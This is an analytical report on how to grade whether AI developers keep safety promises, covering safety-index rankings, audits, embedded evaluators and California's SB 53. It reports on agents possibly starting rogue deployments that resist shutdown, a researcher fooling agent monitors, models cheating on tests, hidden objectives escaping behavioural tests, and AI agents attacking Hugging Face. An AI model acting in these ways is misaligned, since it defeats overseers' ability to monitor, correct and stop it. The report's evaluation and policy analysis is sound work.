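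Silence is even less reassuring when former employees can't speak freely. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a former employee can say about the company. Anthropic promises that any such agreement will leave people free to raise safety concerns, so silence from its former staff is slightly more informative. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so the company has few people who could resign in protest.

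Anthropic's listing will make staff departures harder to interpret. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, to sell all their shares. Some employees will then be rich enough to leave for reasons unrelated to safety. A grader who wants to use departures as evidence should record how many safety staff leave before that date, compare their departure rate with that of other technical staff, and give the most weight to departing staff who name a specific promise.

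## Does a developer's past record predict what it does next?

Outsiders can rarely tell how much influence a company's safety staff have, but they can sometimes see whether it kept its earlier promises. This record should help predict what the company will do next, for two reasons. Companies change slowly, so one that already has a team and a routine for publishing test results will probably publish the next set too. A company known for keeping its word also has a reason to protect that reputation, provided that customers, regulators or staff care about it.

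A developer's past record can mislead if its earlier promises were easy to keep, because most companies keep such promises. It can also mislead if the company's leaders have changed or competition has increased since then. Outsiders know only what the company disclosed or somebody leaked, so a secretive company can have a cleaner record than an open one.

A kept promise is better evidence of a developer's reliability if it was hard to keep. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of all developers are steadfast and keep 80% of their hard promises, while the other half keep 10%. Steadfast developers keep 95% of their easy promises, and the others keep 85%. A grader who hasn't seen a developer's record should give it a 45% chance of keeping its next hard promise. Seeing it keep ten easy promises in a row should raise that to 63%, while seeing it keep one hard promise instead should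 raise it to 72%.

### Four rankings of the same companies

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies four times, beginning with its *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). Six companies appear in every edition. The table shows each one's rank among all the companies graded and its score out of 4.3.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st (2.13) | 1st (2.64) | 1st (2.67) | 1st (2.66) |
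| OpenAI | 3rd (1.32) | 2nd (2.10) | 2nd (2.31) | 2nd (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 2nd (1.55) | 3rd (1.76) | 3rd (2.08) | 3rd (2.01) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 4th (1.11) | 6th (0.62) | 5th (1.12) | 5th (0.88) |
| xAI | 5th (0.75) | 4th (1.23) | 4th (1.17) | 7th (0.65) |
| Meta | 6th (0.65) | 5th (1.06) | 6th (1.10) | 4th (1.32) |

The same three companies have led in every edition. If the rankings in one edition were unrelated to those in the next, the same three of the six would lead both only one time in 20. The order of the other three has had almost no predictive value. It was xAI, Z.ai, Meta in December 2025 and the reverse seven months later.

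xAI's fall from fourth to seventh looks more dramatic than it was, because the Future of Life Institute had put only 0.19 points between fourth and eighth place in December 2025. A small slip could have cost xAI several places. But its score also fell by almost half, so the decline was more than a reshuffling of near-ties. DeepSeek's score fell slightly further, by 0.55 points, and it lost only one place.

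Part of xAI's decline comes from disclosing less. It did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026, after answering the previous one, and its grade for information sharing fell from C to D. Meta answered in 2026 after not answering the previous survey, and it rose to fourth. Answering the survey is itself one of the indicators, and the answers supply evidence for others, so some of these changes may have little to do with how carefully either company handles its models. But disclosure can't explain all of xAI's decline, because the institute's reviewers also criticised it for large gaps in its testing and for reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children.

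The index has also changed. The institute used 42 indicators in the first edition, then 33, 35 and 37. It graded six companies at first and now grades nine. A newly added company can lower an older one's rank, as Alibaba Cloud did to xAI in 2026. The two indicators added that year, on serious incidents and military use, could have changed scores for companies whose behaviour had stayed the same.

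Other features of the index probably make the rankings more stable than the companies are. Four reviewers, Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sneha Revanur and Tegan Maharaj, have sat on every panel, and they may carry their opinions from one edition to the next. Much of the evidence also carries over, because a company's structure and published policies often last for years.

Rankings based on how models behave can look quite different. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that tests model behavior, including how often models cheat to get a good score. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also chairs OpenAI's safety committee. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places on the cheating test, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than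 xAI's Grok 4.7. Other Google models came first at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in a document. None of these results shows whether a company kept a promise.

### Did high-ranked companies keep more promises?

Anthropic shows that a company can rank highly and still abandon a particular promise. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, it dropped its commitment to pause, and its overall score moved by 0.01. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, even though one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers grade a company's practices as a whole, and they still rated Anthropic's the best of the nine. A forecaster who relied on the December ranking would have predicted the July ranking well but wrongly expected Anthropic to keep its pause commitment.

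The index has rarely measured directly whether developers keep their promises. The first edition had an indicator for compliance with public commitments, which the Future of Life Institute dropped in July 2025. The two editions since then have included an indicator on the Seoul commitments, but nothing as general.

The White House study allows a better test because Wang and colleagues graded companies on specific promises. Among the four companies that the institute also graded, they ranked OpenAI first, followed by Anthropic, Google and Meta. The July 2026 index has the same order except that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, and those two were only one indicator out of 30 apart in the study. All four companies weakened their promises to pause, so a high score in the study did not mean a company would keep that promise intact.

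The scores were much better at predicting who would publish a safety framework. Ten companies signed both the White House commitments and the Seoul promise. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence about six weeks before the Seoul deadline.

| White House score | Companies | Finished framework at about the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 66.7% or more | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | 6 of 6 |
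| 53.3% or less | IBM, NVIDIA, Cohere, Inflection | 1 of 4 (Cohere) |

If the scores had been irrelevant, a split this clean would have happened about 3% of the time, or 7% without OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had frameworks when they made the promise. The result is also weaker than it looks because the high scorers are the bigger developers. And since the study measured disclosure, it is not surprising that its scores predicted whether developers would publish something else.

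The institute's first index was a worse predictor of who would keep the same promise. In December 2024, it ranked Zhipu fourth, xAI fifth and Meta last, when none of the three had published a framework. Meta then met the deadline, xAI was late and Zhipu published nothing, which reversed the index's order.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI's large 2023 promise of compute for safety research is a rare example of an expensive commitment that can be followed from start to finish. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced Jan Leike's team on controlling AI systems smarter than people and wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute, the processing power needed to train and run models, was scarce, and OpenAI's product teams also wanted it.

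By May 2024, Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI gave the team a much smaller amount in its ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

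His sources disagreed about when the team's struggle for compute began. Five confirmed Leike's account of it and said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then lost his influence in the company. Another thought the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If the five are right, the promise depended heavily on one senior person arguing for it.

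The wording also gave OpenAI a lot of discretion. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth year. In the announcement, OpenAI dedicated the compute to the problem, not only to the new team, and said it expected many other teams to contribute. Strictly speaking, OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver.

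Still, the reported shortfall is large on most readings. The team existed for about ten of the 48 months, so at an even pace it should have received roughly 4% of the 2023 stock of compute. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that it got only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware, though those percentages may not refer to the same stock. A company that intended to provide most of the compute in the last year would be unlikely to have disbanded the team in the first. The best entry is "broken openly", with a note that outsiders know about the shortfall only because staff talked. A grader who accepts only published evidence would have to write "impossible to tell from outside".

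This promise did not affect OpenAI's first place in the White House study because it was not one of the eight commitments, and Wang and colleagues did not count press reports. OpenAI did not earn the point for giving its trust and safety teams enough resources or authority, but neither did any other company except Google and Inflection.

OpenAI's record after that was mixed. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* reported in August 2024 that nearly half the company's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left, and a year later the Future of Life Institute was still urging OpenAI to rebuild its safety teams. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute of February 2026, OpenAI again resolved vague wording in its own favour, which was unsurprising given how it had handled the compute promise.

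OpenAI's actions in the summer of 2026 would have surprised the same person. The company accepted expensive monitoring and later paused the training of its most capable models. By then, the attack on Hugging Face had made the consequences of carelessness much worse. The record from 2023 was a poor guide because the incentives had changed.

### Google's late model card

Google made a promise that was much easier to keep when it told the White House in 2023 that it would report safety evaluations for significant new models. But it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and did not publish a model card until about three weeks later, and critics found the first version short on detail. Google said the delay was because the release was experimental.

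The White House text set no deadline, so Google could argue that a late report still met the commitment. But a model card is most useful when people start using the model, and members of the public could already use this one. "Avoided by interpretation" is the fairest entry. The lapse was small and probably wasn't about cost, since a model card costs little to write compared with training a model.

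Google's later record is better on ordinary launches than on unusual ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro came with a model card, but the Deep Think upgrade a week earlier led to a dispute. In both disputes over its documentation, Google had treated the release as something less than a new model. A grader should be fairly confident that Google will document a numbered model at launch, and less confident about previews, modes and upgrades, though two disputes are limited evidence for this distinction.

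### Routine promises and costly ones

A developer's past record is a better guide to routine promises than to promises that rarely come due, partly because there is more of it. If a developer releases six models a year, a grader can check six times a year whether it published test results on time. If it did so for 18 of its last 20 releases, about 90% is a sensible forecast for the next one, unless the people responsible have left. A promise to pause might come due once in several years, or never.

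Keeping a promise to publish a report depends mostly on good organisation, which tends to last, while giving up a fifth of a scarce resource, or months of sales, depends on what leaders will sacrifice under that year's pressures. Anthropic had the best record among the large developers but dropped its most demanding commitment. OpenAI had failed to deliver on a demanding promise but later made real sacrifices. Predictions based on past record would have been wrong for both, though they are only two companies.

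For a commitment that demands a large sacrifice, a grader should therefore start with the low rate at which developers have kept such promises and raise the estimate only slightly for a good record on routine ones. Evidence that the developer has already made a comparable sacrifice to keep its word should count for much more, but no large developer has yet clearly done so for a pause commitment. A broken routine promise should also count for more than a kept one. In the invented example, breaking one routine promise would lower the chance of keeping the next demanding one from 45% to 28%, while keeping one would raise it by only about two points.

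## Does outside checking make a commitment more likely to be kept?

A reviewer with access to a company's documents, models and staff could fill the gaps in its public record. But reviewers can check three quite different things:

- The model's capabilities: could it help a novice make a biological weapon?
- The company's risk argument: does the evidence support its claim that the risk is acceptable?
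- The company's adherence: did it run the tests it promised, on time, and act on the results?

Only a check on adherence directly tests whether a company kept its commitment. A check on capabilities helps when a developer might wrongly report that a model is below a capability threshold. A review of the risk argument could find that a model is safe even though the company broke its own rules, or that the company is taking an unacceptable risk even though it followed every rule.

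Most outside checking so far has covered capabilities and risk. METR lists 22 assessments between March 2023 and September 2026. Fifteen evaluate particular models, and the other seven investigate an incident or examine companies' risk assessments and safeguards. METR doesn't present any of them as a compliance review.

### What a grader can see beforehand

The terms of a review are often public before it starts. A grader should look for five things:

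- who chooses and pays the reviewer;
- what the reviewer can see, including which staff it can talk to;
- whether the reviewer can publish a finding the company dislikes;
- how often the review happens, since companies and models change within months;
- what the company has to do about a bad result.

A review that is weak in any one of these respects can expose few breaches even if it is strong in the others. Suppose a review covers half of a developer's commitments, finds 80% of the breaches it looks for, and can publish half of what it finds. It then exposes only 20% of breaches. If exposure costs the developer $500 million, as in the earlier example on precise triggers, the review adds at most $100 million to the expected cost of a breach. That could be enough to make the developer keep a promise to run a test. It wouldn't be enough for a promise to wait two months, since waiting cost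 the invented developer at least $1.3 billion. Even certain exposure would add only $500 million.

### METR's reviews

The broadest review so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it highly robust against attempts to shut it down. METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

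METR's finding was about risk. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the middle of METR's four-week assessment, but METR had not set out to check whether companies were keeping such promises.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of their non-public information. They could also have such information removed, and METR promised to mention a removal only if it thought the removal was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

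Companies that silently withdraw from a review can make their industry look safer than it is. Imagined numbers show how: if ten companies joined and three had serious problems, the true rate would be three in ten. If two of those three then withdrew, readers would see problems at only one company in eight. There is no public sign that any company left METR's pilot, but a silent withdrawal wouldn't produce one.

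METR is unusually open about the pressure it was under. It depends on good relations with the companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. That may have been reasonable in exchange for access, but anyone grading the companies needs to compare them.

METR has looked more closely at Anthropic's own risk assessments. When METR reviewed a 2025 pilot report on sabotage by AI models, Anthropic supplied internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. METR agreed with the company's assessment of the risk. For its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR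 tries to mark the conclusions that rest on non-public evidence, which readers cannot check for themselves.

A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its AI agents, and found weaknesses that no one could have found by reading Anthropic's policy. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

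### Reviews of whether a company followed its rules

Anthropic has promised a compliance review more clearly than any other developer. Under version 3.0 of its policy, it will commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it followed its main procedural commitments. The reviewer could check, for example, whether the company published a Risk Report every three to six months and whether the board received quarterly updates on suspected breaches. These promises are precise enough for a reviewer to tell whether Anthropic kept them.

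The review will not cover "substantive outcomes", such as whether a safeguard was strong enough. The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to publish the review or to do anything in particular about a bad result.

The terms for outside review of Risk Reports are much better. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships there. They receive a nearly complete report, and they can publicly criticise the company's conduct as well as its reasoning. But Anthropic has to commission a review only if the report both covers a "highly capable" model and is heavily redacted.

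The timing of the outside reviews is a weakness. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it, normally after executives have approved it, and have 30 days to comment, so Anthropic could go ahead before they publish anything. The company hopes future reviews will be finished before the board considers the report.

A compliance review compares a company's conduct with the rules currently in force, so even an excellent review can miss that the company has weakened those rules. Anthropic could have dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 and still passed a perfect review that December. Suppose a pause commitment has a 40% chance of still being in force when its trigger is met, and the developer would then obey it half the time. The developer has a 20% chance of keeping that commitment. A review that raised obedience to 90% would raise the overall chance only to 36%.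 A reviewer would partly fix this problem by also comparing each new version of the policy with the old one and publishing what had become weaker.

### How much to trust a clean result

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits with a much wider scope. Auditors would verify a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes decisions.

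The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level 1 and want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, so auditors can't yet rule out serious deception by a company.

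An auditor's ability to catch breaches matters most when the auditor finds nothing wrong. Suppose a grader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer kept a commitment, and the auditor never raises false alarms. A clean report should raise that estimate to 59% if the auditor catches 30% of breaches, and to 91% if it catches 90%.

Brundage and colleagues also want to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They suggest standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also suggest that audit findings lapse when the facts behind them change.

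Some promises are difficult to audit at any level. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of a model's behaviour can't show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that concealed one during the test would produce the same results as a model that had none. They think evidence from inside the model could help, but outside reviewers rarely have the necessary access and the methods are immature. It is therefore much easier for an auditor to confirm that a developer ran a promised test for hidden objectives than to confirm that the released model has none.

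### Embedded evaluators: the promise and the delivery

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman said they would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The case for such access is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

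Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

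METR is a more convincing choice because it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts model access and free usage. On 15 October, about a month after the pledge, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. By its own account, Anthropic has begun to keep its pledge.

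OpenAI has moved more slowly and offered less. In September it published principles for outside assessors, which include time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In October it fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (Formosa Deportiva, 2026), but OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason for the firings, evaluators will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them.

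OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

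Six Apollo researchers are spending four months at OpenAI to study whether models covertly work against their developers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, feasibility or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unflattering. Apollo can publish what employees tell its researchers only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

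Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project, due to start in early December, to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refuses. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Apollo's argument for embedding evaluators is largely about the risks from such models.

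The table compares four arrangements on the five features.

| | METR's four-company review | Anthropic's yearly compliance review | Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and payment | No payment to METR | Anthropic commissions it | Anthropic chooses, after consulting its board and trust | OpenAI approves the staff; no payment |
| Access | Internal models and non-public information | Not specified | Nearly complete report | A few models, selected tests and past transcripts |
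| Publication | Yes, but companies can remove non-public details | No promise | Yes, except confidential details | Yes, but OpenAI can request redactions |
| Frequency | One pilot, with a repeat tentatively planned | About once a year | Only if both conditions hold | One pilot, with a follow-up planned for early 2027 |
| After a bad result | No set consequence | No set consequence | No set consequence | Full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee |

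The last entry for Transluce is the most promising in the table, because that committee can stop a release. Transluce can also take complaints about access or redactions directly to the committee.

These terms still fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, as the researcher Sydney Von Arx complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

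Altman set no deadline, so it is too early to grade his promise "broken openly". A grader should look again after the follow-up with Transluce in early 2027. OpenAI linked the November programme to a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In that voluntary agreement, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that OpenAI has met the accord, so the same four contracts could satisfy it while falling short of Altman's stronger promise.

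### When companies invest in what outsiders can see

A company under review can put its effort into looking careful instead of being careful. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this problem mathematically. In the model, a company sells an AI system to a business customer and chooses how easy to make the system to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. The customer sees both choices and decides how closely to monitor the system. If harm occurs and evidence of it emerges, the company pays a penalty.

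The customer buys only if the system meets a minimum standard of auditability. More openness than that costs money and increases the chance of a penalty, so the company provides exactly the minimum. When the costs of reducing harm are set to 1, its effort is:

effort = penalty × (ordinary exposure + independent audit)

Ordinary exposure is the pressure a company faces from evidence produced by its own openness and its customers' monitoring. This pressure is weak when customers find it hard to switch suppliers, because they then gain little from discovering a problem. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance", in which the company meets the visible standard but reduces harm by less than would be best for society.

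In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60% minus the company's effort. They calculated the first two rows below, and the other three follow from their equations.

| Setting | Independent audit | Penalty | Effort | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is hard | 0 | 1 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Switching is easier | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Switching is hard, weak audit | 0.2 | 1 | 0.41 | 19% |
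| Switching is hard, strong audit | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Switching is hard, strong audit, small penalty | 1 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 48% |

Even a weak independent audit roughly halves the chance of harm. But a strong audit with a small penalty does worse than a full penalty with no audit, because the company loses little by ignoring what the auditor finds.

The numbers are illustrative, and the model concerns harm from products already in use, not promises to pause. A grader can still use its distinction between auditability that the company controls and audit rights that the company can't refuse. Today's embedded evaluators mostly fall into the first category, because the developer invites them and limits their access. The penalty for a bad finding is mainly embarrassment. The model implies that developers will offer about as much access as customers, governments and the public insist on, and that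 a grader can infer little from the existence of a review about what developers do beyond that.

### Do careful companies volunteer?

Companies that expect to pass a review have more reason to invite one. Volunteering could therefore be a sign that a company will keep its commitment, even if the review itself changed nothing, but only while some companies refuse. Suppose half of all developers will keep a given commitment, and that 60% of those volunteer for review, compared with 30% of the rest. Volunteering should then raise a grader's estimate from 50% to 67%. If an agreement like the White House Accord pushes those shares to 95% and 90%, volunteering should raise the estimate only to 51%.

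So far, there is little evidence that companies that volunteer for outside checks are more likely to keep expensive commitments. The four companies that gave METR access for its Frontier Risk Report are the same four that the Future of Life Institute found had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Volunteers also tend to be large American developers. All three assessments that METR lists as having no company involvement were of Chinese models (DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen). A grader who gave companies credit for volunteering would therefore partly be rewarding them for their size and location.

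There is better evidence that reviews improve safeguards. Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses that METR's researcher found when testing its monitoring, though METR (2026) had found none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report. OpenAI also strengthened its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack, which METR helped to investigate, but the attack alone would probably have forced it to. None of the reviews described here is known to have delayed a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on release decisions.

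If an independent reviewer will check a specific promise to run a test or publish a report, and can publish the result, a grader should noticeably raise the estimated likelihood that the developer will keep it. The increase should be small for a promise to pause, unless the reviewer's finding goes to someone who can stop the release or triggers a penalty comparable to what the developer would lose by waiting.

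## Does putting a commitment into law make it hold?

Putting a commitment into law could make a developer more likely to keep it, because a court can fine a company that breaks its promise or order it to change, while an outside reviewer can usually only embarrass it. But it could also lead the developer to promise less.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets each developer decide most of what goes into its safety framework, but requires the developer to follow what it has written. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the main duties apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations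 and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) lists four breaches for which a developer can be penalized: failing to publish a required document, making a forbidden false statement, failing to report a serious incident, and failing to comply with its own framework. Each fine depends on how severe the violation is and can't exceed $1 million.

The ban on false statements covers what a developer claims about catastrophic risk and about its compliance with its framework. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, notes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that made an honest and reasonable mistake in saying it had followed its framework could therefore avoid a penalty for the statement, but California could still fine it for not following the framework.

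Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these fines. A customer or watchdog that spots a breach can publicise it or pass on the evidence, but can't take the developer to court under SB 53. However, the law forbids retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and lets them sue if it happens.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened the bill after the tech industry lobbied against it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. They also dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments of models that developers use only internally. Developers now send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office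 of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. State officials may therefore know that a developer is ignoring its framework when an outside grader does not.

### Who enforces the law, and who can rewrite the promise?

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as being about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Unlike SB 53, Illinois' SB 315 will also require audits from 2028.

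| | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Who can rewrite the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | The developer, if it publishes a reason within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The developer |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | The developer can rewrite its framework, but not the duties in the Act |
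| White House Accord (September 2026) | Nobody | None | The companies that signed it |

EU law leaves developers the least discretion. Under the AI Act, companies with the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks, whatever their own frameworks contain. A developer that signs the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, agrees to write a framework, follow it and send every update to the AI Office. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act. Deleting a promise from a framework is riskier in Europe than in California, because it could put the developer in breach of the Act itself. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But its power to fine these developers began only in August 2026, so there is almost no evidence yet of how it will use that power.

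SB 53 does little to stop developers from rewriting their promises. Read literally, it seems to let a developer weaken a rule, release a model the next day and publish its reason for the change four weeks later. Most retreats from pause commitments happened through revision, so a law that punishes only breaches would not cover most of them.

### What the fines are worth

A company with a run rate of $40 billion takes in about $76,000 a minute, so SB 53's maximum fine equals about 13 minutes of its revenue. The original $10 million maximum would have equalled little more than two hours. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be about $1.2 billion if the company's turnover equalled its run rate, but a fast-growing company's turnover is lower. If the company had booked only $25 billion in the previous financial year, the maximum would be $750 million.

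The table uses an invented 20% chance that a developer receives the maximum fine for breaking a promise. The real chance is probably lower, since regulators rarely start with the maximum.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1.2 billion |
| Share of run rate | 0.0025% | 3% |
| Time needed to earn it | 13 minutes | 11 days |
| Expected fine | $200,000 | $240 million |
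| A promise this could make worth keeping | Publishing a test result | Staffing a security standard at $75–150 million a year |

Either fine would cost a developer less than a long pause. In the earlier example, a two-month wait cost the developer between 3.6% and 18.6% of its run rate, so even if it were certain to be fined the EU maximum, the fine would cost less than the cheapest wait. For a company with a $40 billion run rate, California would need to prove about 1,440 violations for its fines to match the cost of that wait. The EU's power to withdraw a model is a more serious threat, because the developer could lose the sales it broke its promise to protect.

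Legal action can also hurt a developer through publicity. In the earlier example, outsiders recognised 20% of breaches of a vague promise, and each recognised breach cost the developer $500 million. If an active prosecutor raised the share to 60%, the expected cost of a breach would rise from $100 million to $300 million. That increase is 200 times SB 53's maximum fine. If SB 53 makes developers more likely to keep their commitments, it will probably be because an official finding embarrasses them or because customers and investors react to it.

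### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The clearest allegation under SB 53 concerns a promise that should have been cheap to keep. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. As Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, the company undertook to assess each new model for four risks:

- cyberattacks;
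- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

OpenAI would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier came with its own safeguards.

OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Its system cards for these models included no tier for any of the four risks. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, pointed out that the law had let OpenAI choose its own rules and required only that it follow them.

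OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and Astra under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

This reply is reasonable for some of the risks. For example, OpenAI had publicly rated Astra "Critical" for cyber capabilities, so the lack of a tier hid little about that danger. The reply is much less convincing for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk, so pointing to the framework doesn't fulfill a promise to assess loss of control.

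OpenAI may still have assigned the tiers privately. The entry should be "broken openly" if OpenAI promised to publish them, as the Midas Project maintains, and "impossible to tell from outside" if it promised only to assign them. SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a summary of its safety assessments before it releases a new model, whatever its framework promises.

It is unclear why OpenAI left out the tier, since publishing one takes almost no effort. The omission may have been careless, especially if one team wrote the framework for regulators and another wrote the system cards. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid committing to a tier. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a low tier for loss of control would have been hard to defend, and a high one might have required costly safeguards. That can't explain the omission from the June release, which came before the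 attack.

If California treated each release as one violation, OpenAI would face at most $3 million in fines, or about 39 minutes of revenue at a $40 billion annual run rate. If it counted each missing tier separately, the maximum would be $12 million, or less than three hours of revenue. California does not appear to have brought a case over the missing tiers.

### California sues, but under older laws

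The state did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, for a different reason. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed documents from the company. (The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates the subpoena to September, while the International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates it to October.) Bonta's two claims rely on the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither relies on the penalty clause in SB 53.

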